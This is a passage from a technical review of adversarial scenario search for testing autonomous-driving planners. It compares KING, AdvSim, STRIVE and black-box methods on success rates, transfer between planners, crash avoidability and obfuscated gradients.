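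None of these risk functions rewards the adversary for making the ego vehicle stop and stay stopped. If an attack left the ego vehicle stuck, as in many of the failures that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo, the tester would record it as unsuccessful.

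## How the methods compare on equal budgets

The success rates given so far come from different planners, scenes and computing budgets, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that the search method is better. Hanselmann and colleagues removed most of these differences when they compared KING with five black-box methods.

### KING against five black-box methods

Every method attacked AIM-BEV, the planner that takes a bird's-eye grid as input, on 80 routes through four towns in the CARLA simulator. Hanselmann and colleagues ran each route with one, two and four adversarial agents, for a total of 240 searches per method. Each search had 180 seconds on a single graphics card to find a crash in which the adversarial agents stayed on the road and clear of each other.

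Hanselmann and colleagues tuned four of the black-box methods before the test. For CMA-ES with four agents, and for Bayesian optimisation with both two and four agents, the best setting was at the edge of the range they tried, so a wider range might have contained a better one. They ran Bandit-TD with the optimiser settings they had chosen for KING.

| Method | Success, 1 agent | Success, 2 agents | Success, 4 agents | Success overall | Seconds to 50% success (1 / 2 / 4 agents) |
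|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 9.98 / 6.96 / 6.40 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 9.34 / 6.73 / 9.39 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 9.25 / 7.38 / 15.22 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.75% | 68.75% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 11.88 / 10.01 / 22.12 |
| SimBA | 60.00% | 71.25% | 61.25% | 64.17% | 14.14 / 14.35 / 19.68 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | never reached 50% |

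The paper's abstract reports a success rate for KING 20% higher than that of black-box optimisation. This is a relative difference. KING succeeded in 198 searches and CMA-ES in 164, a gap of 14 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily explain the differences between CMA-ES, random search, Bayesian optimisation and SimBA, whose success counts are within ten of each other.

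With one agent, KING takes slightly longer than random search and CMA-ES to cause a crash in half of the scenarios, and with two agents it is still marginally slower than CMA-ES. With four agents, it takes about two thirds as long as CMA-ES and less than half as long as random search. Hanselmann and colleagues link this shift to the number of search variables, which rises from 160 to 640. KING's lead in success rate over the best black-box method is largest with one agent, at 18.75 percentage points, compared with 7.5 with two agents and 10 with four.

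The time to 50% success is also a poor measure of how well the black-box algorithms learn. Bayesian optimisation chose its first 20 candidates at random and caused crashes in half of the scenarios after an average of 6 to 11 rollouts, before it had used its statistical model. CMA-ES reached 50% in 5 to 7 rollouts. Its standard batch has 19 candidates for 160 variables and 23 for 640, so it had probably not finished its first batch.

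### Many of the starting scenes were easy

Even random search crashed AIM-BEV in two thirds of the searches. With four agents, it needed about 10 rollouts to crash half the scenarios, but the full budget of 122 rollouts crashed only 68.75% of them. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, every further 10 rollouts would have halved the number left, and the full budget would have crashed more than 99.9%. Some scenarios must therefore be so easy that almost any disturbance causes a crash, while others are very hard to crash with random changes.

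KING's advantage over random search is in the hard scenes. KING succeeded in 198 searches and random search in 160, so KING must have succeeded in at least 38 of the 80 searches where random search failed. This is better evidence for using gradients than the overall success rate, because a tester doesn't need gradients for scenes that random search can solve.

AIM-BEV was also a weak planner. In a separate test at busy intersections, without an optimised attack, it collided on 17.48% of routes, compared with 3.66% for the rule-based expert it had learned from. It had learned to drive slowly, because the expert's usual target speed is only 4 metres per second. *FREA* (2024), which trains adversaries by reinforcement learning, uses 6 metres per second and more than ten other vehicles, and leaves KING out of most of its comparisons because of such differences.

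The success rates include crashes that no driver could have avoided. With four agents, the rule-based expert avoided about three quarters of the crashes KING generated. Hanselmann and colleagues don't report this figure for the five black-box methods, so KING's lead in solvable scenarios could be larger or smaller than its overall lead.

KING includes no black-box attacks on TransFuser, the planner that uses a camera and LiDAR. Without a random-search baseline, KING's success against TransFuser doesn't show that the gradients helped.

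The effect of a larger budget is also unclear. Bandit-TD partly caught up with the other black-box methods when it had up to 1,000 seconds per route, but Hanselmann and colleagues did not extend the budget for the others. With more time, those methods might have kept improving or levelled off well below KING.

### AdvSim's comparison on P3

Wang and colleagues compared five black-box algorithms, but no method that backpropagates through a motion model. They attacked P3, one of their LiDAR-based systems, by changing the motion of one car. Without an attack, P3 collided in 8.5% of the scenes.

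| Algorithm | Queries per scene | Collision rate | Increase over unmodified scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% | 20.0 points |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% | 14.8 points |
| NES | 400 | 19.1% | 10.6 points |
| SimBA-style random search | 100 | 14.7% | 6.2 points |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 14.6% | 6.1 points |

Bayesian optimisation did best despite having the fewest queries, so a larger budget cannot explain its lead. The order of the other algorithms is less certain because the genetic algorithm had four times as many queries as NES and 16 times as many as SimBA. It might have done worse than either on an equal budget.

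The 28.5% collision rate is doubtful because Wang and colleagues elsewhere report 32.0% for Bayesian optimisation, with the other measures in the row identical. One of the two rates may be a misprint, but Bayesian optimisation ranks first with either.

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't include a plain random search. Bayesian optimisation can test candidates far from the recorded scene, while SimBA moves away from it in small steps. Bayesian optimisation may have done better partly because it tested bigger changes. A plain random search would have shown how much of its lead came from the statistical model.

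### Why the rankings differ

Bayesian optimisation was the best algorithm in AdvSim's tests against P3, but it did no better than random search in KING's tests against AIM-BEV. One likely reason is that KING has more variables to optimise. It uses 160 per agent, while AdvSim would need 28 for one car over six seconds if it used half-second steps.

The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation predicts a scene's score on the assumption that similar scenes get similar scores, so its predictions are most reliable near scenes already tried. With 28 independent variables drawn uniformly from their ranges, the distance between two random candidates typically differs from the average by about 11%, compared with only about 2% for 640 variables. With 640 variables, all candidates are therefore almost equally far from each other, and the model gives little basis for choosing between them.

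The smoothness of the score also matters. AdvSim's finite set of trajectories makes its score uneven, which hurts the gradient estimators and probably SimBA, because its small steps can leave the trajectory unchanged. KING's cost is based on distances and has no such finite set, and SimBA did about as well there as Bayesian optimisation. Bandit-TD came last even with the smoother score. Its iterations are slow, and it completed only about a third as many as random search.

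Another difference is that P3 drives in open loop, while AIM-BEV drives in closed loop and can react to each change for 20 seconds. For much of the search against P3, the optimiser is therefore steering a car into a fixed path, which is probably easier to learn from 75 scores.

A KING search stops at the first valid crash, while AdvSim keeps the trajectory with the highest score. Because that score also rewards plans that stray from the human driver's path, an AdvSim search can find a crash and then discard it for a higher-scoring scene without a crash.

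The methods complete different numbers of rollouts in the same computing time. With four agents, random search completed 122 rollouts in the 180-second budget, while KING completed 89 because it needs extra time to compute gradients. If each rollout took a minute, that extra time would hardly matter, so both methods would complete almost the same number of rollouts and KING's lead would probably grow.

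### Newer comparisons

AdvSim (2021) and KING (2022) attacked planners that newer ones have since replaced. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare gradient-based and black-box attacks on equal budgets against a current trajectory-based planner.

Seyam and colleagues attacked two current planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, but only with gradients. They report 30 GPU-hours, against an estimated 4,300 for a gradient-free search with the real planner, but most of the difference is time spent rendering video. A black-box search could also avoid that rendering by using their surrogate. Their search takes up to 2,400 gradient steps per scene, and running CMA-ES or random search on the surrogate for the same computing time would show how much the gradients contribute.

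Other recent studies run several attacks on the same scenes without giving them equal budgets. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) includes KING and AdvTrajOpt, another gradient-based attack, in tests on recorded Waymo traffic. It reports these collision rates:

| Attack | Replayed human drive | Car-following model | Learned driver |
|---|---|---|---|
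| Recorded traffic, no attack | – | 19.03% | 16.80% |
| KING | 23.28% | 24.49% | 21.26% |
| AdvTrajOpt | 69.64% | 26.92% | 28.95% |
| CAT, which selects from a list | 90.08% | 43.13% | 36.84% |
| Rule-based attack | 100% | 74.70% | 69.64% |

KING barely improves on recorded traffic here, but these figures are weak evidence against it. In their tests of SAGE, Nie and colleagues ran KING in the same simulator and also on Waymo scenes, and its adversary hit the car replaying the human drive in 40.85% of them instead of 23.28%. On their measure of how far the adversary's speeds differ from real traffic, KING scored 255.5, while every other method scored below 10. A gap that large suggests a fault in the re-implementation or the measurement.

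In tests by Nie and colleagues, the rule-based attack did best against all three ego vehicles. It caused a learned driver to collide in 65.57% of scenes, but its penalty for physically implausible motion was about 114, compared with 3 for CAT. A fair comparison therefore needs equal limits on the adversary's motion as well as equal budgets.

None of the three ego vehicles in the table is a trajectory-based planner. The same study also tests two such planners, PlanTF and SMART, but only to measure the benefit of adversarial training, not to compare attacks. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) runs AdvSim and a trajectory-optimisation attack on the same routes, with 800 scenarios per method, but against agents trained by reinforcement learning. Peng and colleagues compare AdvSim with STRIVE on a rule-based planner.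 In their tests, STRIVE can switch to a different adversarial car during the search, while AdvSim must keep its initial one.

### Cost per step, access and scaling

KING's timings show that a gradient can take little compute when it passes only through a simple motion model. A KING iteration takes 37% longer than a random-search iteration with either one agent or four, although the number of derivatives rises from 160 to 640. Bayesian optimisation becomes slower relative to random search as agents are added, taking 0.16 seconds longer per iteration with one agent and 0.58 seconds longer with four.

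In the table, $n$ is the number of search variables, and "output trajectories" can also mean the path the ego vehicle drives in closed loop.

| Method | Cost of one step | Planner access | Effect of more variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | One rollout | Pass or fail | Same cost per step, but useful combinations get rarer |
| SimBA | One rollout | Output trajectories | At least $n$ steps to try each variable once |
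| Genetic algorithm | One rollout per candidate, 32 per generation in AdvSim | Output trajectories | More combinations for the population to cover |
| CMA-ES | One batch, usually about $4 + 3\ln n$ rollouts | Output trajectories | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ covariance parameters to learn |
| Bayesian optimisation | One rollout and a model update | Output trajectories | Model needs many more scores to be useful |
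| Finite differences | $n + 1$ rollouts | Output trajectories | Cost rises in proportion to $n$ |
| NES | 20 rollouts in AdvSim | Output trajectories | Noisier estimate from the same number of rollouts |
| Bandit-TD | About three times as long as a random-search step in KING's test | Output trajectories | Noisier estimate from the same number of rollouts |
| KING, direct path | One rollout and a backward pass, 37% longer than a random-search step | The ego vehicle's path | Almost no change in cost |
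| KING, both paths | About 2.4 times as long as a random-search step | Gradients, and a differentiable renderer | Almost no change in cost |
| STRIVE | One rollout, a surrogate fit and a backward pass | Output trajectories | 32 variables per vehicle, however long the scene |
| Distilled surrogate | A forward and backward pass through the surrogate, with no planner rollout | Weights | Little change in cost |

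The cost column measures total computation, not elapsed time. A tester with 32 machines can run a whole generation of AdvSim's genetic algorithm in the time of one rollout, while KING's steps must run one after another. Extra machines let KING attack more scenes at once but do not shorten a single search. On a large cluster, a black-box search of one difficult scene could therefore finish first even if it uses far more computation in total.

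## Whether a scenario found against one planner breaks another

Nearly every method compared above needs the planner under test, or a copy of part of it, during the search. A tester who has neither during the search can attack a different planner, save the motion of the other cars, and replay that motion against the target. This works only if the scenarios transfer, meaning that they also make the target planner fail.

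Suppose the attacked planner drives at 15 metres per second, and the optimiser times another vehicle's cut-in to clip its front corner four seconds into the scene. A second planner driving at 13.5 metres per second is 6 metres further back at that moment, so it has that much more room when the same cut-in is replayed. The replayed cut-in still endangers the second planner if it is violent enough to threaten almost any driver, or if both planners have the same fault.

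### AdvSim's four planners

Wang and colleagues tested each of their four LiDAR-based systems on the scenes that Bayesian optimisation had found against each of the other three. The table gives collision rates within five seconds and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same system's rate on unmodified scenes.

| Scenes | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
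| Found against IL | 25.2% (+4.8) | 17.1% (+2.6) | 9.5% (−2.6) | 6.8% (−1.7) |
| Found against NMP | 24.9% (+4.5) | 42.2% (+27.7) | 14.5% (+2.4) | 14.0% (+5.5) |
| Found against PLT | 21.2% (+0.8) | 21.5% (+7.0) | 31.6% (+19.5) | 13.1% (+4.6) |
| Found against P3 | 26.4% (+6.0) | 24.2% (+9.7) | 22.2% (+10.1) | 32.0% (+23.5) |

PLT crashed in 9.5% of the scenes found against IL, but it crashes in 12.1% of the same scenes when they are unmodified, so the attack made them no harder for PLT. The same is true of P3. Without the unmodified scenes for comparison, PLT's 9.5% could be mistaken for evidence that the attack sometimes transfers. Out of 409 scenes, PLT crashed in about eleven fewer after the attack and P3 in about seven fewer. These drops may be due to chance, or the attack may have moved the nearest car away from a place where it had been a danger.

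On average, the attack raised the collision rate by 18.9 points for the system it targeted and by 4.1 points for the others, so about a fifth of the effect transferred.

Attacks on IL transferred poorly because they hardly worked on IL itself, causing only about 20 more collisions than the unmodified scenes. AdvSim saves a scene from every search, with or without a crash, so each row of the table mixes successful and failed attacks. Transfer would probably be higher if a tester kept only the scenes that crashed the attacked planner.

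Scenes found against P3 transferred best. They raised PLT's collision rate to 22.2%, an increase about half as large as that from attacking PLT directly. They also made IL crash slightly more often than a direct attack on IL did, though the difference is only five scenes. Wang and colleagues link this to P3 being the most robust of the four planners. That is plausible, since an attack on a robust planner has to find scenes where a crash is hard to avoid, and those are more likely to make other planners crash too. But the evidence comes only from P3. Scenes found against PLT, the second most robust planner on unmodified scenes, transferred no better on average than those found against NMP.

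Similar design may be another reason, since PLT uses the same backbone network as P3, but it can't be the main one. Scenes found against P3 raised NMP's collision rate almost as much as they raised PLT's, and scenes found against PLT affected P3 less than half as much as P3's scenes affected PLT.

All of these tests are open-loop. In closed loop, two planners have more time to bring the car to different positions before a fixed cut-in arrives, so I expect saved trajectories to transfer less well, but these tests don't measure that.

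### Scenes that are hard for every planner

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, report more encouraging evidence of transfer among four camera-based planners: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They generated scenes in which another car passes close to the ego vehicle's logged path, kept those in which one planner failed, and ran the other three on them. A "substantial portion" of the scenes made the other planners fail as well.

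The design makes a high transfer rate likely. The search did not target any planner, so its scenes don't depend on one planner's behavior. A planner also fails a scene if even one of its roughly 39 plans leads to a collision. If every planner failed half of all the generated scenes by this standard, half of any filtered set would transfer even if the planners' failures were unrelated. The transfer rate should therefore be compared with the failure rate before filtering. Xu and colleagues give collision rates for the unfiltered scenes, but per plan rather than per scene. Those averages rose from 0.1–0.3% in ordinary driving to 1.0–7.1% in the generated scenes, which suggests that the scenes were hard for all four planners even before filtering.

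The same scenarios can affect two planners differently. Zeng and colleagues ran two learned planners in closed loop on the same 82 scenarios in which a car ahead brakes. Flow Planner failed in 57% of them and Diffusion Planner in 28%, even though the scenarios had been built around Diffusion Planner's plan. In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues found that some safety-critical scenarios transferred better than others among four driving agents trained by reinforcement learning.

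Planners can share faults because of their training data. Hanselmann and colleagues found that AIM-BEV and TransFuser fail in similar ways despite taking different inputs. Both handle merges badly, and both rely on other cars keeping to the centre of their lanes and stopping where they should at junctions. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the simulated traffic both planners were trained on, in which cars rarely behave otherwise. They attacked the two planners separately, so the results are evidence of a shared weakness but do not measure transfer.

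Attacks that alter camera images seem to depend much more on the individual network, since Bouzidi and colleagues found that their pixel changes barely transferred between planners with different architectures.

A tester can also save the adversary's policy instead of its trajectory. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains an adversarial driving policy against one diffusion planner and then swaps the planner without retraining the policy. The policy scored 87.8% on the paper's responsibility measure with a simpler diffusion planner and 86.0% with a planner of a different design. Because a policy can adjust its timing to the car in front of it and a saved trajectory cannot, a tester can't use these figures to predict how well a replay would work.

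### Training on another planner's scenes

Seyam and colleagues measured transfer by its effect on training. They retrained each planner, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 50 scenes found through its own surrogate, and then on the 50 found through the other's. The table shows closed-loop collision rates in NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
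|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Found against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Found against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 15.8 points with its own scenes and by 12.3 points, more than three quarters as much, with DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points with its own scenes but by only 6.7 with SparseDrive's. Each planner scored higher in every run with its own scenes than in any run with the other planner's.

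Even the 6.7-point drop may not be due to the attack on SparseDrive. Scripted scenes with the same kind of escape trajectory also brought DiffusionDrive down to 30.8%, with a slightly higher overall NeuroNCAP score. The compute-intensive search against SparseDrive therefore lowered DiffusionDrive's percentage no further than scripting did.

SparseDrive seems easier to improve with any adversarial data. Scripted scenes alone, with a different kind of escape label, cut its collision rate by 10.1 points, so its 12.3-point gain from DiffusionDrive's scenes is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks.

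The two sets also differed in attack type, with cut-ins dominating only the one found against DiffusionDrive. The set found against SparseDrive therefore probably gave DiffusionDrive less practice with cut-ins. However, the more varied set helped the other planner less, although one might have expected it to help more.

With two planners there are only two cross-planner results, and they suggest rather different conclusions. Seyam and colleagues acknowledge that a third architecture would be needed to confirm the trend. Training benefit is also an indirect measure, because a planner can learn from a scene without crashing in it. They report how often each planner crashed in its own 50 rendered scenes, but not in the other planner's. Testing each planner on the other's scenes would be more direct, and would need no further rendering because the videos already exist.

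### A later version of the same planner

Developers often keep the scenarios that crashed one version of a planner and replay them on the next. Hanselmann and colleagues did this with AIM-BEV. They used KING to collect about 300 solvable crashes and held out a fifth of them for testing, with no ego starting location shared between the training and test scenarios. They then fine-tuned AIM-BEV on three datasets and replayed the held-out scenarios with the adversarial agents' trajectories fixed. They also tested each version on 82 routes through busy intersections, each with a hand-crafted scenario.

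| Further training | Collisions, saved KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-crafted scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.48% |
| Ordinary data | 57.14% | 19.51% |
| Adversarial data | 28.57% | 6.10% |
| Both | 28.57% | 8.13% |

The original planner crashed in 100% of the scenarios because only scenarios that crashed it could enter the set. More training on the same ordinary data removed 43% of the crashes without making the planner any safer at the hand-crafted intersections. That is 60% of the total drop in the crash rate from 100% to 28.57%. Hanselmann and colleagues included this control because they suspected that a planner could avoid some of the fixed trajectories just by driving in a different style.

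A planner can avoid a saved crash by driving only slightly differently. If a retrained planner drives 5% slower than the original's 15 metres per second, it is 3 metres further back after four seconds, and a cut-in that used to clip its front corner now passes ahead of it. KING also stops searching at the first contact between the cars, so many of the saved crashes are probably marginal.

Two equally safe versions can therefore get very different results. Suppose the old and new versions each crash in 30 of 100 possible scenarios, and 17 of those scenarios are the same. On the scenarios saved from the old version's crashes, the old version crashes in 100% and the new one in 57%. If the tester had saved the new version's crashes instead, the old version would look safer.

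AdvSim's retraining results show a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested P3 on adversarial scenes, which appear to be the ones found against the original P3. Training on adversarial scenes reduced its collision rate in this test from 32.0% to 17.7%. Training on challenging real scenes, with no adversarial ones, reduced it to 21.1%, about three quarters of that improvement.

Scenes found against other planners give a fairer measure of how much adversarial training helps P3, because they weren't selected for making P3 crash. Training reduced P3's collision rate by 45% on scenes found against P3, but by only about a fifth on scenes found against the other three systems. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in benefit, since the training scenes targeted P3's particular weaknesses, but selecting scenes because P3 crashed in them would also produce a gap in the same direction.

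Compared with the ordinary-data control, KING's adversarial training still halved the collision rate on the saved scenarios and cut collisions at the hand-crafted intersections by more than half. The intersection result is stronger evidence because those scenarios were not chosen for crashing the original planner. The NeuroNCAP tests that Seyam and colleagues used are stronger evidence for the same reason.

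### Replaying the scenarios or rerunning the attack

*RiskStage* (2026) fine-tunes three planners with different shares of adversarial data, including none, and compares them on a fixed set of 119 adversarial scenarios. Adversarial data could lower each planner's collision rate relative to the version fine-tuned without it. Both versions received further training, so that alone can't explain the reduction. Because the scenarios were fixed, the comparison can't show whether a new search would find just as many crashes elsewhere.

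Individual replays are even weaker evidence. Nie and colleagues show scenes in which their adversarially trained planner reacts earlier than the original Plan-R1 and avoids its failures. These examples help explain what changed, but they were chosen because the new planner avoided the failure, so they can't show how often it fails where the original didn't.

To compare two versions of a planner fairly, the tester has to rerun the attack on each, with the same starting scenes, limits on the adversarial agents and computing budget. The tester then compares the attack success rates, so neither version is at a disadvantage because the test scenarios were found against it. Hanselmann and colleagues report no such rerun for the retrained AIM-BEV. At three minutes per route, repeating KING on their 80 standard routes would take at most four GPU-hours.

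*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* comes closer by testing its drivers under several attack methods. One of its adversarially trained drivers crashed in 18.7% of scenes with recorded traffic, 30.0% under CAT and 32.3% under the paper's own attack. Testing on recorded traffic alone would have missed many of these crashes.

Rerunning an attack takes more work when it depends on a surrogate. After retraining the planning head, a tester using the method of Seyam and colleagues would have to copy the new head, check that the adapter still matches it, and spend another 100 GPU-hours on the search and rendering. An outside tester would also need the new weights. Someone who has only a saved scenario set can't rerun the attack, and should at least include scenes found against several planners and report each planner's collision rate on the unmodified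 versions.

The old scenarios are still worth keeping. If the new version crashes in one of them, the developer has a reproducible failure that retraining did not fix. If it doesn't, the tester can start a new search from the saved motion, and moving the cut-in by only a few metres may be enough to cause the crash again.

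## What a found failure, or none, says about the planner

A crash in simulation counts against the planner only if a reasonable driver could have avoided it and the other car moved as a real car might. Testers use very different methods to check whether a crash was avoidable, and the percentages they publish have different denominators.

| Method | Test of avoidability | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
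| AdvSim | The recorded human path stays clear | 100% pass, by design | Attacks |
| STRIVE | An optimised ego trajectory avoids the collision | 86.8% pass | Crashes of the rule-based planner |
| KING | A rule-based expert drives through safely | About 20% fail | Starting scenarios, with or without a crash |
| Distilled surrogate | A trajectory clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second delay | 15% fail | Attacks |

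### Could the ego vehicle have avoided the crash?

AdvSim requires the recorded human path to stay clear, which excludes many useful tests. Suppose another car cuts in 12 metres ahead and slows down, so that a driver would have to brake gently. Nobody cut in during the recording, so the recorded driver did not brake, and the recorded path runs into the other car. AdvSim therefore discards the scenario, even though it is a fair test of whether the planner brakes in time.

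Rempe and colleagues allow such attacks and look for an escape afterwards. They keep the other vehicles on their adversarial trajectories and optimise the ego vehicle's latent vector so that it avoids the collision and still moves plausibly. The attack succeeded in 27.4% of scenes, and they found an escape for 86.8% of those crashes, so about 24% of scenes led to an avoidable crash.

Unlike a driver, this optimiser has access to the other car's whole future path, so it can plan to slow down before the cut-in begins. Zeng and colleagues cite STRIVE as an example of these early reactions, which their own method rules out.

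KING's expert and the expert controller in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) both drive the scene. But KING's expert has information that the planner lacks, and its failure doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable. In tests by Hanselmann and colleagues, it sometimes crashed even without an optimised attack. Finding an escape shows that a driver with the same information could have avoided the crash, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

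Seyam and colleagues include a reaction time, so an ego vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 metres before it can respond. Their 4-metre margin is strict, because it also rejects scenes in which the ego vehicle could pass the attacker with 3 metres to spare. That is sensible for choosing training examples, but it means that fewer than 15% of the attacks may have been truly unavoidable.

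*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a formula instead of a search. A crash counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5\ \text{metres},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is 6.5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the required distance is 18.8 metres. The formula has no reaction time, and a single good moment is enough. If the other car starts to cut in one second before impact, the road was still clear two seconds before impact, so the crash counts as avoidable even though the driver had no reason to brake at that point. The paper treats the result as only weak evidence of a fault that developers could correct.

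### Who was at fault?

A car waiting at a red light might avoid being hit from behind by driving through the light, but nobody would blame it for staying. A planner is therefore at fault only if it could have avoided the collision by driving as a reasonable driver would.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rules for automated lane-keeping systems, uses a careful and competent driver as a benchmark. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* counts a crash as the planner's fault only if a model of such a driver would have avoided it. Its adversary, CARS, is trained to cause such crashes. On nuScenes, the main driver model would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes it caused, a Japanese model 79.7%, and a third model, based on safe distances, 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. The models disagree on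 the remaining 24%, so whether those crashes count as the planner's fault depends on which model the tester chooses.

In the same comparison, STRIVE's crashes rarely met the criterion under any of the three driver models, although Rempe and colleagues had found escapes for most of their crashes. CARS has an advantage because its training targets this criterion, and the planners differ too. But the standards also differ greatly, because STRIVE's escapes can use knowledge of the future, while the reference drivers brake after a delay. A "solvable" STRIVE crash is therefore much weaker evidence that the planner was at fault than the label suggests.

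A crash can pass the fault test and still involve impossible motion, so testers need to check each crash for physical violations as well as fault. When the CARS adversary used a simpler output layer, only 25.0% of the crashes that the main driver model could have avoided were free of physical violations, compared with 97.2% for the full version.

Collisions from behind are especially hard to judge. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 metres per second with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared for a cut-in, and the driver behind brakes just as hard one second later. That driver needs a gap of 15 metres and has only 10, so the cars collide. Rempe and colleagues found that crashes from behind were the type that most often had no escape, and they usually attributed these crashes to a negligent driver behind.

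Now suppose the cut-in required braking at only 3 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle had braked that gently, the car behind would have stayed at least 7 metres away. That car was still following too closely for an emergency stop, but the planner's needlessly hard braking helped cause the crash.

Several of the methods described earlier avoid the problem by excluding cars behind the ego vehicle or discarding crashes from behind. This can hide unnecessary braking or limits in the planner's design. Rempe and colleagues found that most of the crashes from behind in their tuning set occurred under every setting they tried, because their planner cannot change lanes. A tester who keeps these crashes should at least simulate a following car that can brake, since a replayed car will hit the ego vehicle after almost any slowdown.

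### A search that finds nothing

An attack success rate is a lower bound on how vulnerable the planner is. If an optimiser finds valid crashes in 60% of the starting scenes, such crashes exist in at least 60% of them, and the other 40% may contain crashes it missed.

The experiments on AIM-BEV show that this bound can be loose. With an equal budget, KING found nearly three times as many crashes as Bandit-TD, so a tester who had run only Bandit-TD might have called the planner fairly robust. KING did slightly worse when it also used gradients through the planner, so the additional access didn't tighten the bound.

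No search can cover much of the space. With one adversarial agent, KING has 160 variables, and even two possible values for each would give about $10^{48}$ combinations. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that optimisation and reinforcement learning usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. A search that uses a surrogate can also miss failures that the surrogate does not reproduce.

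*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks by adding errors to the truck's perceived position of a nearby car during a cut-in, without changing the car's planned manoeuvre. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. An adaptive stress testing policy trained to choose the errors caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model trained repeatedly on the most dangerous samples caused them in 3.1%.

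The useful result is that the chosen error model allowed crashes that 2,000 random runs had missed. Neither percentage is the truck's crash rate in normal use. The stress testing policy relied on much less likely errors than the diffusion model, whose errors were about as likely as random ones.

Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as unavoidable, because avoiding them would have required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared. But on average, the required braking passed this limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Unless the danger first appeared at that point, the truck could have stopped in time if it had braked earlier, so some of these crashes may have become unavoidable because the planner waited too long.

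Random runs do support a statistical statement. If the truck crashes with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of 2,000 runs without a crash is $(1-p)^{2000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.15%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the truck crashes in fewer than 0.15% of runs with this scenario and error model. A more general bound in Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, is

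$$2e^{-2Np^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs without a failure. It gives a limit of only about 3% for the same data.

Neither formula works for an optimiser's search, because the candidates depend on one another and aren't drawn from any distribution of traffic. Two thousand KING iterations without a crash would therefore give no upper limit on the crash rate. A tester who reports such a result should state the level of planner access, the number of rollouts, the starting scenes and the limits on the other cars, because changing any of these could have produced a crash.

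### When gradients make a planner look robust

A gradient-based attack can fail because the planner drives well or because the gradient gives no useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against altered inputs to neural networks, all from one conference and all supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made harmful inputs harder to find by gradient but did not remove them. New attacks designed around this problem could still find such inputs.

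*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three causes of obfuscated gradients, and a planner can have all of them by accident:

- Shattered gradients come from steps without a correct derivative, such as picking the highest-scoring candidate trajectory.
- Stochastic gradients come from random steps. DiffusionDrive, for example, adds noise to its starting trajectories.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from running a network repeatedly on its own results. In a closed-loop rollout, each plan affects what the planner observes next.

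Suppose a planner ignores a car in the next lane until its wheels cross the lane marking. While the car is still on its own side, moving it 10 centimetres closer doesn't change the plan, so the gradient through the planner is zero. An attack that used only this gradient would stop there, so it wouldn't reveal that the planner brakes too late once the car crosses.

This kind of flatness doesn't affect KING's direct path, but that path can still mislead the search, as in the earlier braking example. Against a planner that keeps its distance well, KING could use its whole budget on harder braking and never try a cut-in from the side that would have worked.

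Black-box search is a good cross-check because it uses only scores, not gradients. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail are a strong sign of obfuscated gradients. The same comparison works for planners. KING failed in 42 of its 240 searches on AIM-BEV, and running random search for three minutes on each of those scenes would take about two GPU-hours. Any valid crash that random search found would show that KING's failure in that scene was not evidence that the planner was safe.

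If random search also found nothing, the tester would learn much less, since random search is weak with hundreds of variables. Checking for the five usual signs of obfuscated gradients doesn't settle the matter either, because Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that these signs don't identify every case. As a simple check, the tester can relax the limits on the other car until a crash should be inevitable, for instance by letting it stop dead one metre ahead; an attack that still finds nothing is broken.

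### The whole system and its parts

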